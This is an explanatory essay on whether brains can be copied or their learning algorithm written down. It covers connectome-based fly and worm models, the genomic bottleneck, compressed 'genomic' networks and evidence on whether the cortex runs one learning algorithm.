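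Modellers can train on recordings instead. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) combined wiring data with measurements of cells and synapses to model about 67,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex. They trained the model only on brief responses to drifting stripes, and it generalized to new contrasts and natural scenes. So the approach isn't limited to insects, though this model covers only one brain region, whose function is fairly well understood.

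### What moved Eon's simulated fly?

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. According to Futurism, Eon had connected a brain model based on Shiu's work to NeuroMechFly v2, a physics simulation of a fly's body developed in Lausanne. Shiu is now a senior scientist at the company. One of Eon's cofounders called the virtual fly the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours, and said that viewers were watching a copy of a biological brain make a body move.

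The brain's wiring can't have produced all of that movement. Motor neurons for the proboscis are in the brain, so the connectome could supply the command to drink. But the motor neurons for the legs are in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart to a spinal cord, which Shiu's model doesn't include. For grooming, the model ends at the neurons that carry the command out of the brain. At most, then, the connectome determined when to walk or groom, and other software converted those commands into movements of the leg joints.

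In the statements Futurism quotes, the cofounder says that "motor commands flow out" and the body executes them. He doesn't explain how the team converted neural firing into movement, or how much of the coordination came from ready-made controllers. Without those details, readers can't tell how much the wiring contributed to any behaviour in the video, except perhaps drinking.

Lifelike movement doesn't show that a copied brain is in control. In 2025, DeepMind researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results, to train a controller for a simulated fly body without taking the neural activity from a connectome. A better test would be to shuffle the weights in Eon's brain model, as Shiu's team did in 2024. If the fly still walked and groomed at the right moments, the wiring would not be responsible for that behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu,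 acknowledge that the field has no standard tests and want ones that cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances.

Futurism also reports that the brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy. That matches Shiu's 101 correct predictions out of 106, but accuracy across all the tests was 91 per cent. The cofounder argues that if a fly can do this, a mouse is a question of "scale, not of kind". This assumes that connectomes generally predict activity well, but the worm's doesn't.

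### The worm's map is a poor guide to its activity

Suppose a map shows ten synapses from neuron A to neuron B, and B fires when its input reaches 7 millivolts. A spike from A makes B fire if each synapse contributes 1 millivolt, but not if each contributes half a millivolt, and the map doesn't show which is true. Neuromodulators can also change how strongly B responds. Gap junctions, which let current pass directly between neurons, can be invisible in the images. Shiu's team had to ignore them because they are invisible in FlyWire.

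The worm *C. elegans* is good for measuring how much this matters because it has so few neurons. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and filmed how the others responded. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs, activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second.

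They then predicted the same responses from the connectome, using a model that lets signals travel along every path in the network. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but the overall agreement was poor. The model's *R*² was below 0, on a scale where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than guessing the average response every time. The team then let a computer choose the best strength and sign for every connection on the map. The predictions improved but remained poor, so uncertain synaptic strengths were probably not the only problem.

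The wiring diagram omits, among other things, chemical signalling outside the synapses. Neurons can release neuropeptides that drift through the surrounding fluid and affect cells the neurons aren't connected to. The team tested mutant worms that lack a protein needed for this release, and their activity matched the map somewhat better than that of normal worms. In normal worms, activating a neuron called RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the connectome model predicted would not respond. In the mutants, those responses shrank or disappeared. The team found 53 more pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way.

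These results may overstate the problem. The worms were immobilized and their genetic modifications made them sluggish, so their brains may not have worked normally. The prediction also relied on assumptions about how worm neurons behave, some of which may be wrong. Randi and colleagues add that signaling by drifting peptides may work especially well in a tiny animal and might be slower or weaker in a mammal's larger brain. Even so, the worm's connectome is the most mature of any animal's.

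The fly results look much better partly because the tests were easier. Shiu's team mostly asked whether a neuron would respond or a behaviour would occur, in two well-studied circuits with strong paths from sensation to action. Randi's team asked how large the response would be in thousands of neuron pairs across the worm's head. Shiu and colleagues cite the worm findings and expect their model to do badly where signalling outside synapses matters. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* suggests another reason. In its analysis of the fly's wiring, small groups of neurons act almost independently, so stimulating one has little effect on the rest. If real flies work like this, a model could get feeding and grooming right while being wrong about much of the brain.

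### How many neurons would someone need to record?

Recordings of neural activity can supply some of what a wiring diagram leaves out. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) found that recordings from a small number of neurons may be enough if the wiring is known. The strongest reason to think that a mammal's brain couldn't be copied had been that modellers might need recordings of nearly all its neurons.

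The researchers used pairs of artificial networks, in which a "teacher" stood in for a brain and a "student" had the teacher's connections but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to input. They trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it could predict the activity of the others. Some teachers were based on the fly's head-direction system, its internal compass, and others on a movement circuit in fly larvae.

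*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that a connectome alone often left several possible patterns of activity, but recording a small subset of neurons could rule out the wrong ones. The number of neurons needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it, and not on the size of the network. In a neural compass, for example, the activity of many neurons mostly reflects the direction the animal is facing, so recording a few neurons is enough to infer a lot about the rest. When the student network didn't have the teacher network's connections, it couldn't predict the unrecorded neurons.

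This weakens the argument that copying is impossible, since a mouse has far too many neurons to record but perhaps not too many independent patterns. But the students obeyed the same kind of equations as their teachers, so it was always possible for a student to match its teacher. Modellers of real brains don't have that advantage. If a brain relies on drifting peptides that the model can't represent, more recordings of the same kind may not help. It is also unclear how many independent patterns a human brain produces in a lifetime of varied tasks, but it could be far more than a fly's compass does.

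### A copy also needs the learning rule

The fly models can't learn. Shiu's model has fixed weights, so pairing a smell with sugar a thousand times would have no lasting effect on it. Lappalainen's team used backpropagation to find realistic settings, not to model how flies learn, and the finished model has no learning rule.

A scan of the synapses wouldn't show how to fix this, as the nine-pixel network from earlier illustrates. After training, its weights are +1 on the four sides, −1 on the corners and 0 at the centre. Two machines could have these same weights, one that still has the learning rule and one that doesn't. They would give the same answers to the plus sign and the X, and nobody could tell them apart by reading off the weights.

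Suppose someone wants a horizontal bar, with the left, centre and right pixels lit, to count as an X. Both machines get a total of 2 and classify it as a plus. The first machine applies its rule and lowers those three weights by 1. The bar then scores −1, so it counts as an X, while the original plus still scores 1 and the original X scores −5. The first machine now classifies all three patterns correctly, but the second will always classify the bar as a plus.

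A copied brain would likewise be a snapshot unless someone added plasticity, the ability of its synapses to change.

Hanson's argument allows for this, since his cell models have to "change internal states" as real cells do. But a good cell model is then harder to build, because it has to include the learning rule. Modellers could still copy the brain without knowing why the rule produces intelligence, but they would have to discover much of what people who want to write the brain's algorithm are looking for. Once someone had the rule, training a new network with it might be easier than scanning an existing brain. The scan would still be useful if the brain's architecture or inherited wiring proved hard to work out in other ways.

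### Training a network to imitate brain recordings

In *WBE and DRL*, Branwen proposes a middle route meant to avoid both the scan and the search for the rule. He suggests showing the same images to many people while recording their brain activity. A computer would then train an artificial network to match one person's activity, adjust the network's starting point so that it could match the next person's more easily, and repeat. He treats each brain as a slightly different version of one general algorithm and hopes the network will learn what the brains have in common. He credits the broader idea to an online commenter, starspawn0, and thinks it could plausibly lead to AGI long before anyone emulates a brain.

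The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports on a related effort, in which teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on foundation models of the brain. These are large networks trained on vast amounts of brain data, and the teams hope they will keep improving with more data, as language models did. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink all released or began building such models in 2026. In November, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also explain it, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body.

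Stanford's project aims to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The team calls the planned model a digital twin, but it would be a simulation rather than an emulation, in the sense used earlier. One of the project's main data sources is functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen and flow and can't detect single neurons or spikes. Many different circuits could produce the same scans, so a network could predict the scans well without working the way the brain does.

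A good way to expose this is to disturb the brain and check whether the model still predicts what happens. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* reports such a test on networks fitted to electrical recordings, which are much more detailed than MRI. Standard networks predicted poorly when experimenters used light to change neurons' activity in ways that weren't in the training data. In simulated data, some biological features, such as spiking neurons and separate groups of excitatory and inhibitory cells, improved the predictions.

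Someone who only wants a capable machine may not care whether it passes this test, because a network that imitated people's brain activity well enough might reason usefully even if its circuits were nothing like the brain's. But the network would normally keep learning by backpropagation, whatever rule the brain uses. To count as brain-like AGI, it would have to acquire the brain's way of learning from the recordings, and matching people's responses to pictures doesn't show that it has.

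## How short could the brain's algorithm be?

A child inherits the brain's learning algorithm through a fertilized egg, which carries most of its inherited information in DNA. The size of the human genome therefore sets a rough upper limit on the algorithm's length.

### A list of connections would not fit

DNA is a sequence of base pairs, each of which can take one of four forms, so recording each pair takes two bits. The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs, according to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (Khan and Venkatesan, 2024). That makes about 6.4 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes, roughly the amount of data in an hour of streaming video.

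In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) calculated how much space a list of the brain's connections would need. Naming one neuron out of 100 billion takes log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>11</sup>), or about 37 bits. A brain with 10<sup>14</sup> connections would need 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or about 460 terabytes, just to record where each connection goes. That is about 580,000 times the size of the genome.

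If each neuron could connect only to its 100,000 nearest neighbours, naming a target would take 17 bits instead of 37, but the list of connections would still be over 250,000 times too long to fit in the genome. The genome must therefore hold rules for wiring a brain rather than a list of its connections. Zador calls this limit on inherited wiring the genomic bottleneck.

The worm *C. elegans* doesn't face the same limit. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out that a table of which of its 302 neurons connect to which takes 302 × 302 bits, or about 91,000. The worm's genome has about 100 million base pairs, enough to hold that table about 2,000 times over. The human genome is only about 30 times as long, but the human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons.

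### One formula for a million connections

The nine-pixel network from earlier shows how a rule can replace a list. One formula produces all nine of its finished weights:

weight = *m* − 2*n*

A pixel's weight depends on how many rows and columns separate it from the centre. The larger count is *m* and the smaller is *n*. The weight is 1 for a side pixel (*m* = 1, *n* = 0), −1 for a corner (*m* = 1, *n* = 1) and 0 for the centre (*m* = 0, *n* = 0).

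The formula also works on a grid of 1,001 by 1,001 pixels, where the middle row and column make the plus and the two diagonals make the X. It sets just over a million weights, which give the plus a score of 501,000 and the X a score of −501,000.

This formula builds a network that can do one job from the start and never changes with experience, so the formula is not a learning rule. The one-line learning rule from earlier is about as short, but its network starts out untrained and has to learn from some pictures. A genome can hold both kinds of rule. The genomic bottleneck limits their combined length but doesn't show how much of the genome goes to each.

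Biologists know of wiring rules that save space. Growing nerve fibres recognize their targets by molecules on the cell surface, and many brain regions repeat the same small circuit. But Shuvaev and colleagues note that such rules mostly explain repetitive structures. Nobody has shown how they could produce something as specific as a rat's inborn fear of the smell of a fox.

### Nielsen's estimate from chimpanzees

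Michael Nielsen tried to get a tighter estimate in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* by comparing people with chimpanzees. The two genomes differ at roughly 125 million of their 3 billion base pairs, or 250 million bits at two bits each. Nobody knows how much of this concerns the brain, so Nielsen assumed half, or 125 million bits. English text carries about one bit per letter, so that equals about 25 million words, or 30 copies of the King James Bible. He wrote that no single person could understand that much, but a group of specialists perhaps could.

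He estimates that a full description of the brain's connections would take 70 quadrillion bits, about half a billion times as many as the 125 million in the genetic description. This ratio is lopsided because it compares the difference between two genomes with the whole of one brain. Using the whole human genome instead lowers it to about 11 million, which is still large enough to support his main inference that genes can supply only the brain's broad architecture and basic principles.

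The chimpanzee figure limits the length of the algorithm only if the important part evolved after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, about five million years ago. Nielsen guesses that it did, though he admits that this may be "human chauvinism". Zador sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks. If Zador is right, the learning algorithm is much older than that split and the 125 million bits may mostly describe later adjustments to it, such as a larger brain, so the whole genome is the safer limit.

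The table converts these sizes into source code, at one byte per character and 40 characters per line.

| | Size | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| A program that Nielsen thinks is too short for intelligence | 40 kilobytes | 1,000 |
| Human–chimpanzee differences that he assigns to the brain | 16 megabytes | 390,000 |
| The whole human genome | 0.8 gigabytes | 20 million |
| A list of the human brain's connections | 460 terabytes | 12 trillion |

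Nielsen finds the evidence on whether a simple algorithm exists inconclusive, including the size of the genome. In one experiment, scientists rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the hearing cortex, which then developed some features of visual cortex. This hints at common principles. Specialized brain regions, and behaviours that appear in every culture, point towards many separate mechanisms. He expects AI to need many simple, powerful ideas, and quotes the mathematician Jack Schwartz's remark that some developments may be "one hundred Nobel prizes away".

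### How tight is the limit?

The part of the genome that matters for intelligence may be far smaller than 0.8 gigabytes, because the same DNA also has to build the liver, the bones and the immune system. Genome length is also a poor guide to the length of the brain's program. Zador notes that one species of lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human.

But this limit is too high to show that the algorithm is compact. A program of 20 million lines could hold Minsky's "vast diversity" of mechanisms; 500 mechanisms, for example, could each take 40,000 lines. The genome argument rules out an inherited list of connections, but not a large collection of inherited mechanisms.

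An adult brain can still hold more than 0.8 gigabytes of information. Experience, chance and repeated patterns must account for the rest of the 460 terabytes. Experience alone is unlikely to, since a person would have to store nearly 6 million bits every second, day and night, to fill in the whole list by the age of 20. Chance plays some part, because even genetically identical animals in nearly identical surroundings develop differently, as Mitchell and Cheney (2024) point out in *The Genomic Code*. An algorithm for intelligence wouldn't have to reproduce those chance differences, though a copy of a particular brain might.

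### The cell that reads the genome

The 0.8 gigabytes also leaves out the machinery that turns DNA into an animal, including the proteins in a fertilized egg that read the DNA and the packaging that exposes some stretches of it and hides others. Mitchell and Cheney reply that the parents' genomes directed how both were made, so they aren't a wholly separate inheritance. But the genome also relies on physics and chemistry that no parent had to encode, since proteins fold and membranes stretch by themselves and the genome only guides them.

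This matters because the length of a description depends on what reads it. Computer scientists define the Kolmogorov complexity of an object, *K*, as the length of the shortest program that produces it. For any two programming languages, A and B,

*K*<sub>A</sub> ≤ *K*<sub>B</sub> + *c*

where *c* is the length of a program, written in A, that can run programs written in B. Suppose A is the programming language Python, and B is the system of egg and chemistry that runs DNA. The description of a working newborn brain in B is at most 0.8 gigabytes. To use that description on a computer, someone would also need *c*, a program that simulates a growing embryo. Nobody knows how long *c* would be. The laws of physics might fit on a few pages, but a computer that applied them to every molecule of an embryo would take far too long to produce a brain.

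A short description can be useless in practice. Zador gives the example of finding the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules. The task fits in one sentence, but carrying it out takes a huge amount of computation. Growing a brain may be similar, since Hiesinger argues that nobody can work out what a genome will build without running the process. People who hope to write the brain's algorithm want to avoid embryonic development by finding a principle that works without the cell's chemistry. If such a principle exists, it might be much shorter than the genome.

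### Could anyone read the program?

Mitchell, a geneticist, and Cheney, a computer scientist, think it is wrong to compare the genome to source code that someone could read line by line. The genome doesn't contain explicit steps in order, as a computer program does, or a part for each part of the organism, as a blueprint does for a building. They propose that it works more like the middle of an autoencoder.

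An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses data, such as pictures of horses, into a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. Because the middle layer can hold only a few numbers, the network has to capture what horses have in common. Its second half, the decoder, can turn new sets of numbers into pictures of new horses. By analogy, evolution does the compressing, the genome is the narrow layer, and the growing embryo is the decoder. The analogy is inexact because an embryo has to build its decoder as it grows, and each animal inherits the compressed numbers instead of learning them from examples.

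In such a code, no single number represents the ears or the tail. Mitchell and Cheney borrow an image from the biologist Conrad Waddington, who in 1957 drew development as a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys. The landscape is a sheet of canvas, pulled into shape from below by ropes tied to pegs. Each peg represents a gene. Most valleys depend on many pegs, and moving one peg changes the canvas in many places. A 0.8-gigabyte program of this kind could be much harder to understand than 20 million lines of ordinary software.

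There is some hope for Nielsen's team of specialists, because breeders can change one trait of an animal without changing all the others that the same genes affect. Mitchell and Cheney conclude that combinations of genes can act as separate controls even when single genes don't. But their paper is a proposal and includes no experiment to test it. They also leave some questions open, including how much of an organism's development results from physics alone, which amounts to asking how big *c* is.

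### A small network that builds a large one

*Complex computation from developmental priors* acknowledges that it remains a mystery how development turns a genome into circuits for particular tasks. Shuvaev and colleagues left the biology aside and tested whether a small set of numbers could generate a large artificial network that works before any training.

A large "phenotype" network does a task, and a small "genomic" network generates its weights. In the simplest experiment, each neuron in the large network has a label of ten binary digits. The genomic network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them, much as *m* − 2*n* turned a pixel's position into a weight. Running it on every connected pair gives all the large network's weights.

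The goal was to find a genomic network *G* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

*J*(*G*) = *E*<sub>0</sub>(*G*) + *λH*(*G*)

*E*<sub>0</sub> is the large network's error before any training, which measures its inborn ability. *H* is the amount of information in the genomic network, which the team approximated by counting its parameters. The positive number *λ* sets how heavily a longer genome is penalized. In practice, they chose a size for the genomic network and then minimized the error.

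In each training cycle, the team briefly trained the large network on its task, trained the genomic network to predict the large network's weights, and then replaced those weights with the predictions. After 500 cycles, the large network had settled on weights that the genomic network could reproduce and that still worked for the task.

The first task was MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The large network had 636,010 parameters and classified 98 per cent of the digits correctly after ordinary training. The second task was CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. A network with about 1.4 million parameters classified 89 per cent of these correctly. Random guessing scores 10 per cent on both tasks.

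| Task | Parameters in the genomic network | Compression | Accuracy before any training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% |
| MNIST | 1,353 | 470-fold | 91% |
| MNIST | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9,378 | 146-fold | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,798 | 361-fold | 56% |

Shuffling the generated weights for MNIST reduced accuracy to chance, so their arrangement mattered, not just their general size.

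The researchers hoped that compression would keep only the most useful features, which would help with new tasks. They first tested this by starting a network with the compressed MNIST weights and training it on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothes in the same format. It learned slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights, as though it first had to unlearn the digits. They blamed the simplicity of the tasks, which a network could solve without learning anything general about images.

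Harder tasks gave better results. Weights trained on CIFAR-10 helped a network learn to read house numbers in street photographs, and the compressed version helped as much as the original, with 92 times fewer parameters. When the team transferred only the first layer, which detects simple visual features, the network reached 50 per cent accuracy in about 3.2 passes through the data with the compressed weights, against 4.8 with the uncompressed ones. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch, probably because those layers were specific to the old task.

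The team also trained a simulated cheetah to run. Without compression, it often found odd ways to collect its reward, such as gliding along on its back. With 4.9-fold compression, it ran normally from the first attempt, and it adapted faster when the team raised gravity by half. A short description may therefore have an advantage besides saving space, because it has less room for tricks that work in only one setting. The Fashion-MNIST result shows that compression doesn't always bring this advantage.

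### How far does the experiment support a short algorithm?

The experiment shows that some large, capable networks have short descriptions. It reached about 3,500-fold compression on a video game with little loss, but a list of the human brain's connections is 580,000 times larger than the genome. There is reason to expect higher ratios in larger networks, because the smallest possible genomic network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. For example, 37 bits are enough to give each of 86 billion neurons its own label. Nobody has tested whether a genomic network that small could produce anything useful at the scale of a brain.

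The experiment is weak evidence about how to find such descriptions. Both the inner loop, which trained the large network, and the outer loop, which trained the genomic one, used gradient descent. This method calculates which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, and evolution involves no such calculation. The outer loop also copied what the large network had learned back into the genome, whereas animals can't write what they learn into their DNA. Shuvaev and colleagues call this biologically unrealistic, but argue that the overall effect resembles natural selection, which can gradually make a useful learned behaviour innate.

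The genomic network also contains no learning rule. The researchers supplied backpropagation and the architecture of the large network, and left both out of the compression figures. On CIFAR-10, compressed networks performed better at first but learned no faster than others. The team suggests that future versions could search for learning rules and wiring together.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, June 2026) applied the idea to a network that grows. The team gave networks a stream of 1s and 0s and trained them to report whether the last few digits contained an odd or even number of 1s. As the task required remembering more digits, the team added copies of one module of 20 to 80 neurons. Every copy had the same internal connections, but the links between modules had to differ, so the team trained a small generator to produce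 those links.

With 80 neurons per module, each new module adds 6,400 links. Training these links directly means finding a weight for each one, while the generator needs only about ten more numbers to represent the new module. The description therefore stays almost the same length as the network grows, as a compact and scalable algorithm would require. Networks with generated links also withstood random changes to their weights better when the modules had fewer than 60 neurons. The result held on a second memory task, in which the network had to match the latest digit with earlier ones.

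Both tasks suit a generator unusually well because each new module does nearly the same job as the one before. The generators were also sensitive to their random starting values, and some took much longer than others to begin learning. Hamidi and colleagues used backpropagation throughout and left evolutionary search to future work.

*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) models something closer to a genome that encodes both wiring and learning. Its networks grow from a compact set of developmental instructions, and evolution also tunes a simple learning rule with two parameters shared by all synapses. The grown wiring had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over random wiring. However, that figure is based on only 65 competent random networks, whose weights also followed a different distribution from those of the grown networks. The study didn't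 test whether other compact encodings would do as well.

In those experiments, the wiring affected performance more than the learning rule did. Zador expects something similar in animals, whose behaviour he thinks is mostly innate. If that is true of people, the learning rule could be a small part of what they inherit, and a programmer who discovered the rule would still have to work out the starting architecture.

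## Does the cortex run one general learning algorithm?

The human cortex handles sight, hearing, movement, language and planning. If it learns each of these in a different way, someone writing the brain's learning algorithm would have to discover every method. But if the whole cortex uses one method, most of the work would be figuring out how a single patch learns.

### From similar tissue to a shared algorithm

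In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle argued that the cortex looks much the same throughout. Similar kinds of neurons sit in similar layers, and many of their connections run vertically, forming narrow columns. He proposed that every area performs the same basic operation, and that visual cortex differs from auditory cortex mainly because its signals come from the eyes. Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer turned brain theorist, popularized the idea in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. The AI researcher Andrew Ng later promoted it as the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis.

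Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, extended the idea to the whole brain, which he calls a universal learning machine. Such a machine starts with a learning algorithm, a rough architecture, a reward system and a small library of simple built-in circuits. It has to learn everything else, including how to recognize faces and how to plan. Cannell contrasts this with the view, common in evolutionary psychology, that the brain evolved separate mental tools for many different tasks.

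Similar tissue across the cortex is only weak evidence that its areas learn in the same way. Two identical laptops can run a chess program and a tax program, and their chips would look the same. Likewise, two patches of cortex could look alike while their synapses held different inherited programs. To rule this out, someone would have to show that the differences between areas come from learning.

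### What "from scratch" means

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, part of his series on the safety of brain-like AGI, Steven Byrnes says he thinks that over 90 per cent of the human brain, by volume, learns from scratch. He means that this part of the brain starts out useless to the animal, "outputting fitness-improving signals no more often than chance", until it learns something within the animal's lifetime. The nine-pixel neuron learned from scratch in this sense, because with all its weights at zero it classified every picture as an X and was right half the time.

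The cortex and the striatum, a deeper structure involved in choosing actions, make up about 80 per cent of the brain, and the cerebellum adds about 10 per cent. Byrnes puts all three in the part of the brain that learns, and he counts the hippocampus and some of the amygdala as cortex. The main exceptions are the brainstem and the hypothalamus, which he says are active and useful from birth. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* endorses this division, but Byrnes isn't sure how many neuroscientists would. He lists the modeller Randall O'Reilly as a supporter of the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, and expects most evolutionary psychologists to disagree.

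A brain part that learns from scratch can still inherit its learning rules, its large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each area learns. Byrnes says that the cortex could have 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 places and still meet his definition of learning from scratch. He doesn't believe it does, but his argument for a single algorithm is separate from his 90 per cent claim.

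Learning from scratch also differs from plasticity in general. One circuit in the hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive after it has won many fights. This is plasticity, but the circuit may be adjusting only a single number, like the score in a video game. Making the circuit a thousand times larger would achieve nothing, whereas an algorithm that learns from scratch would probably do better with more room to store what it learned.

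An animal can also learn things that don't come from the outside world. Byrnes imagines a bird that inherits a sense of what a good song sounds like but no instructions for singing one. It could learn to sing by trial and error, judging its own attempts. Every bird of that species would end up with much the same song, and an observer would reasonably call the song innate.

### Byrnes's evidence

Byrnes argues that anyone who accepts a uniform cortex should also accept that it learns from scratch. Engineers can train one type of artificial network to produce text, images, music or robot movements by giving it different data, so learning could explain how one cortical algorithm does many jobs. He can't see another explanation. The main alternative to learning from scratch is "evolutionary pretraining", the idea that evolution has already given the cortex useful starting weights. The genome's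 small size limits how detailed those weights could be, but the compression experiments described earlier suggest that it doesn't rule them out.

Byrnes bases his argument for uniformity on more than the cortex's similar appearance. Most of the human cortex has six layers, but some older parts have three, and anatomists find fairly continuous gradations between the two. Byrnes points out that an algorithm can't gradually change into an unrelated one and stay useful at every step, whereas two versions of the same learning algorithm could be connected in this way by shrinking one component until it disappeared. This is reasonable evidence that the two kinds of cortex are related, though evolution can also change what a structure does in small steps.

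Another argument concerns pattern separation, in which a layer of cells mixes incoming signals in many combinations before passing them on. Suppose a neuron has to learn to tell whether exactly one of two pixels is lit, a small version of the odd-or-even task that the one-line rule could not learn earlier. If a fixed cell that fires only when both pixels are lit supplies a third input, weights of 1, 1 and −2 solve the problem, and the one-line rule reaches them after three rounds of practice.

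In that example, someone chose the useful combination by hand. The cerebellum, the hippocampus and many areas of cortex seem to produce huge numbers of combinations instead, so that some will be useful by chance. Byrnes thinks the fine wiring that produces these combinations is random. If so, genes couldn't set useful weights for the next layer in advance, because weights that suited one animal's wiring would be wrong for another's. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in the equivalent wiring, but he isn't sure whether the same is true of vertebrates.

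Any useful behaviour that an animal hasn't learned should come from outside the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, so newborns should provide a direct test. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who claim that the cortex doesn't control a baby's eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and only slowly begins to. But results from newborns are hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, because babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. Even a real ability could have been learned in the womb, and a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn.

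These alternative explanations also make Byrnes's hypothesis hard to refute. A critic would need to find a useful behaviour, show that the animal hadn't learned it, and trace it to the cortex. Byrnes says most of his confidence comes from years of assuming the hypothesis and finding that he could still explain what he read about the brain. Other people can't easily check this evidence, and a flexible enough theory would pass the same test even if it were false.

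### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

The rewired ferrets mentioned earlier offer a more direct test, because one area of their cortex received signals that normally go to another. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published the results in two papers in 2000.

Signals from the eye normally reach visual cortex through a relay in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Signals from the ear reach auditory cortex through a different relay. One day after the ferrets were born, surgeons cut off the auditory relay from its usual input and destroyed the superior colliculus, one of the eye's normal targets. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory relay. The surgeons left the path from that relay to auditory cortex intact, so the cortex kept its own connections but received signals from the eyes.

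Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, studied the animals as adults. In normal visual cortex, many neurons respond best to edges at a particular angle, and neighbouring neurons tend to prefer similar angles. Around some points, called pinwheel centres, the preferred angles are arranged like the blades of a toy windmill. The team showed the ferrets moving stripes and imaged the surface of the cortex to look for this arrangement. They also recorded from single neurons and injected a tracer to see which cells were connected. The table gives their averages.

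| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to stripes, in spikes per second | 14.2 | 13.7 | Imaging found no response |
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | None |
| Patches of connected cells around an injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |

Neurons in the rewired cortex were as selective for angle as those in normal visual cortex, but their map of preferred angles had larger, less regular regions and only a quarter as many pinwheel centres. The connections across the cortex had also changed. They formed as many patches as in visual cortex and tended to link cells that preferred similar angles, but the patches were larger and less regularly spaced. Since the surgeons hadn't touched these connections, the new input must have shaped them.

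The animals could also use this cortex to see. The second team, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur, wanted to know whether a ferret would experience these signals as light or as sound. They rewired only one side of the brain. According to Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006), they trained the animals to go one way for a light on the normal side and the other way for a sound, then showed a light to the rewired side. The ferrets went the way they had learned to go for light.

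The rewired animals could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones through the new pathway, but their vision was less sharp than normal. Earlier recordings from such animals had shown that cells in the rewired auditory cortex each responded to a larger part of the visual field than cells in visual cortex do. Some of the loss of sharpness may come from the surgery, or from the kind of signals the auditory relay received, since most of its input came from a different class of eye cell from those that mainly supply visual cortex.

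The rewired brain also kept some of its original structure. *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging* notes that fibres from the eyes formed clusters in the auditory relay, as they do in the visual one, but the auditory relay's cells kept their usual arrangement. Sur told MIT News that the environment doesn't "write on a blank slate" (*MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn*).

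### What did the ferrets' cortex learn?

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, doubt that the auditory cortex took on a new function in the rewired ferrets, though they accept that the animals needed it to see. Destroying it largely stopped them from detecting light on the side it served, but they still detected sound. Destroying the usual visual relay made no significant difference. But noticing a light doesn't require neurons that respond to angles. A general ability to detect signals, which auditory cortex already had, might have been enough.

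That criticism is fair for the light test, but telling coarse stripes from fine ones takes more than detecting a signal. The stripe test still doesn't show that the ferrets used the new map of angles. To show that, researchers would have to train the animals to distinguish stripes at different angles and then see whether damaging the rewired cortex removed the ability.

Makin and Krakauer also describe an experiment in which researchers destroyed the patch of a mouse's cortex that responds to one whisker. If cortex could freely take on new functions, neighbouring neurons that hadn't responded to that whisker should have started to, but none did. Some neighbours already responded to it weakly, and their responses grew stronger only when the researchers plucked the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on that one. Makin and Krakauer conclude that cortex strengthens abilities it already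 has and can't take on wholly new functions, even early in development.

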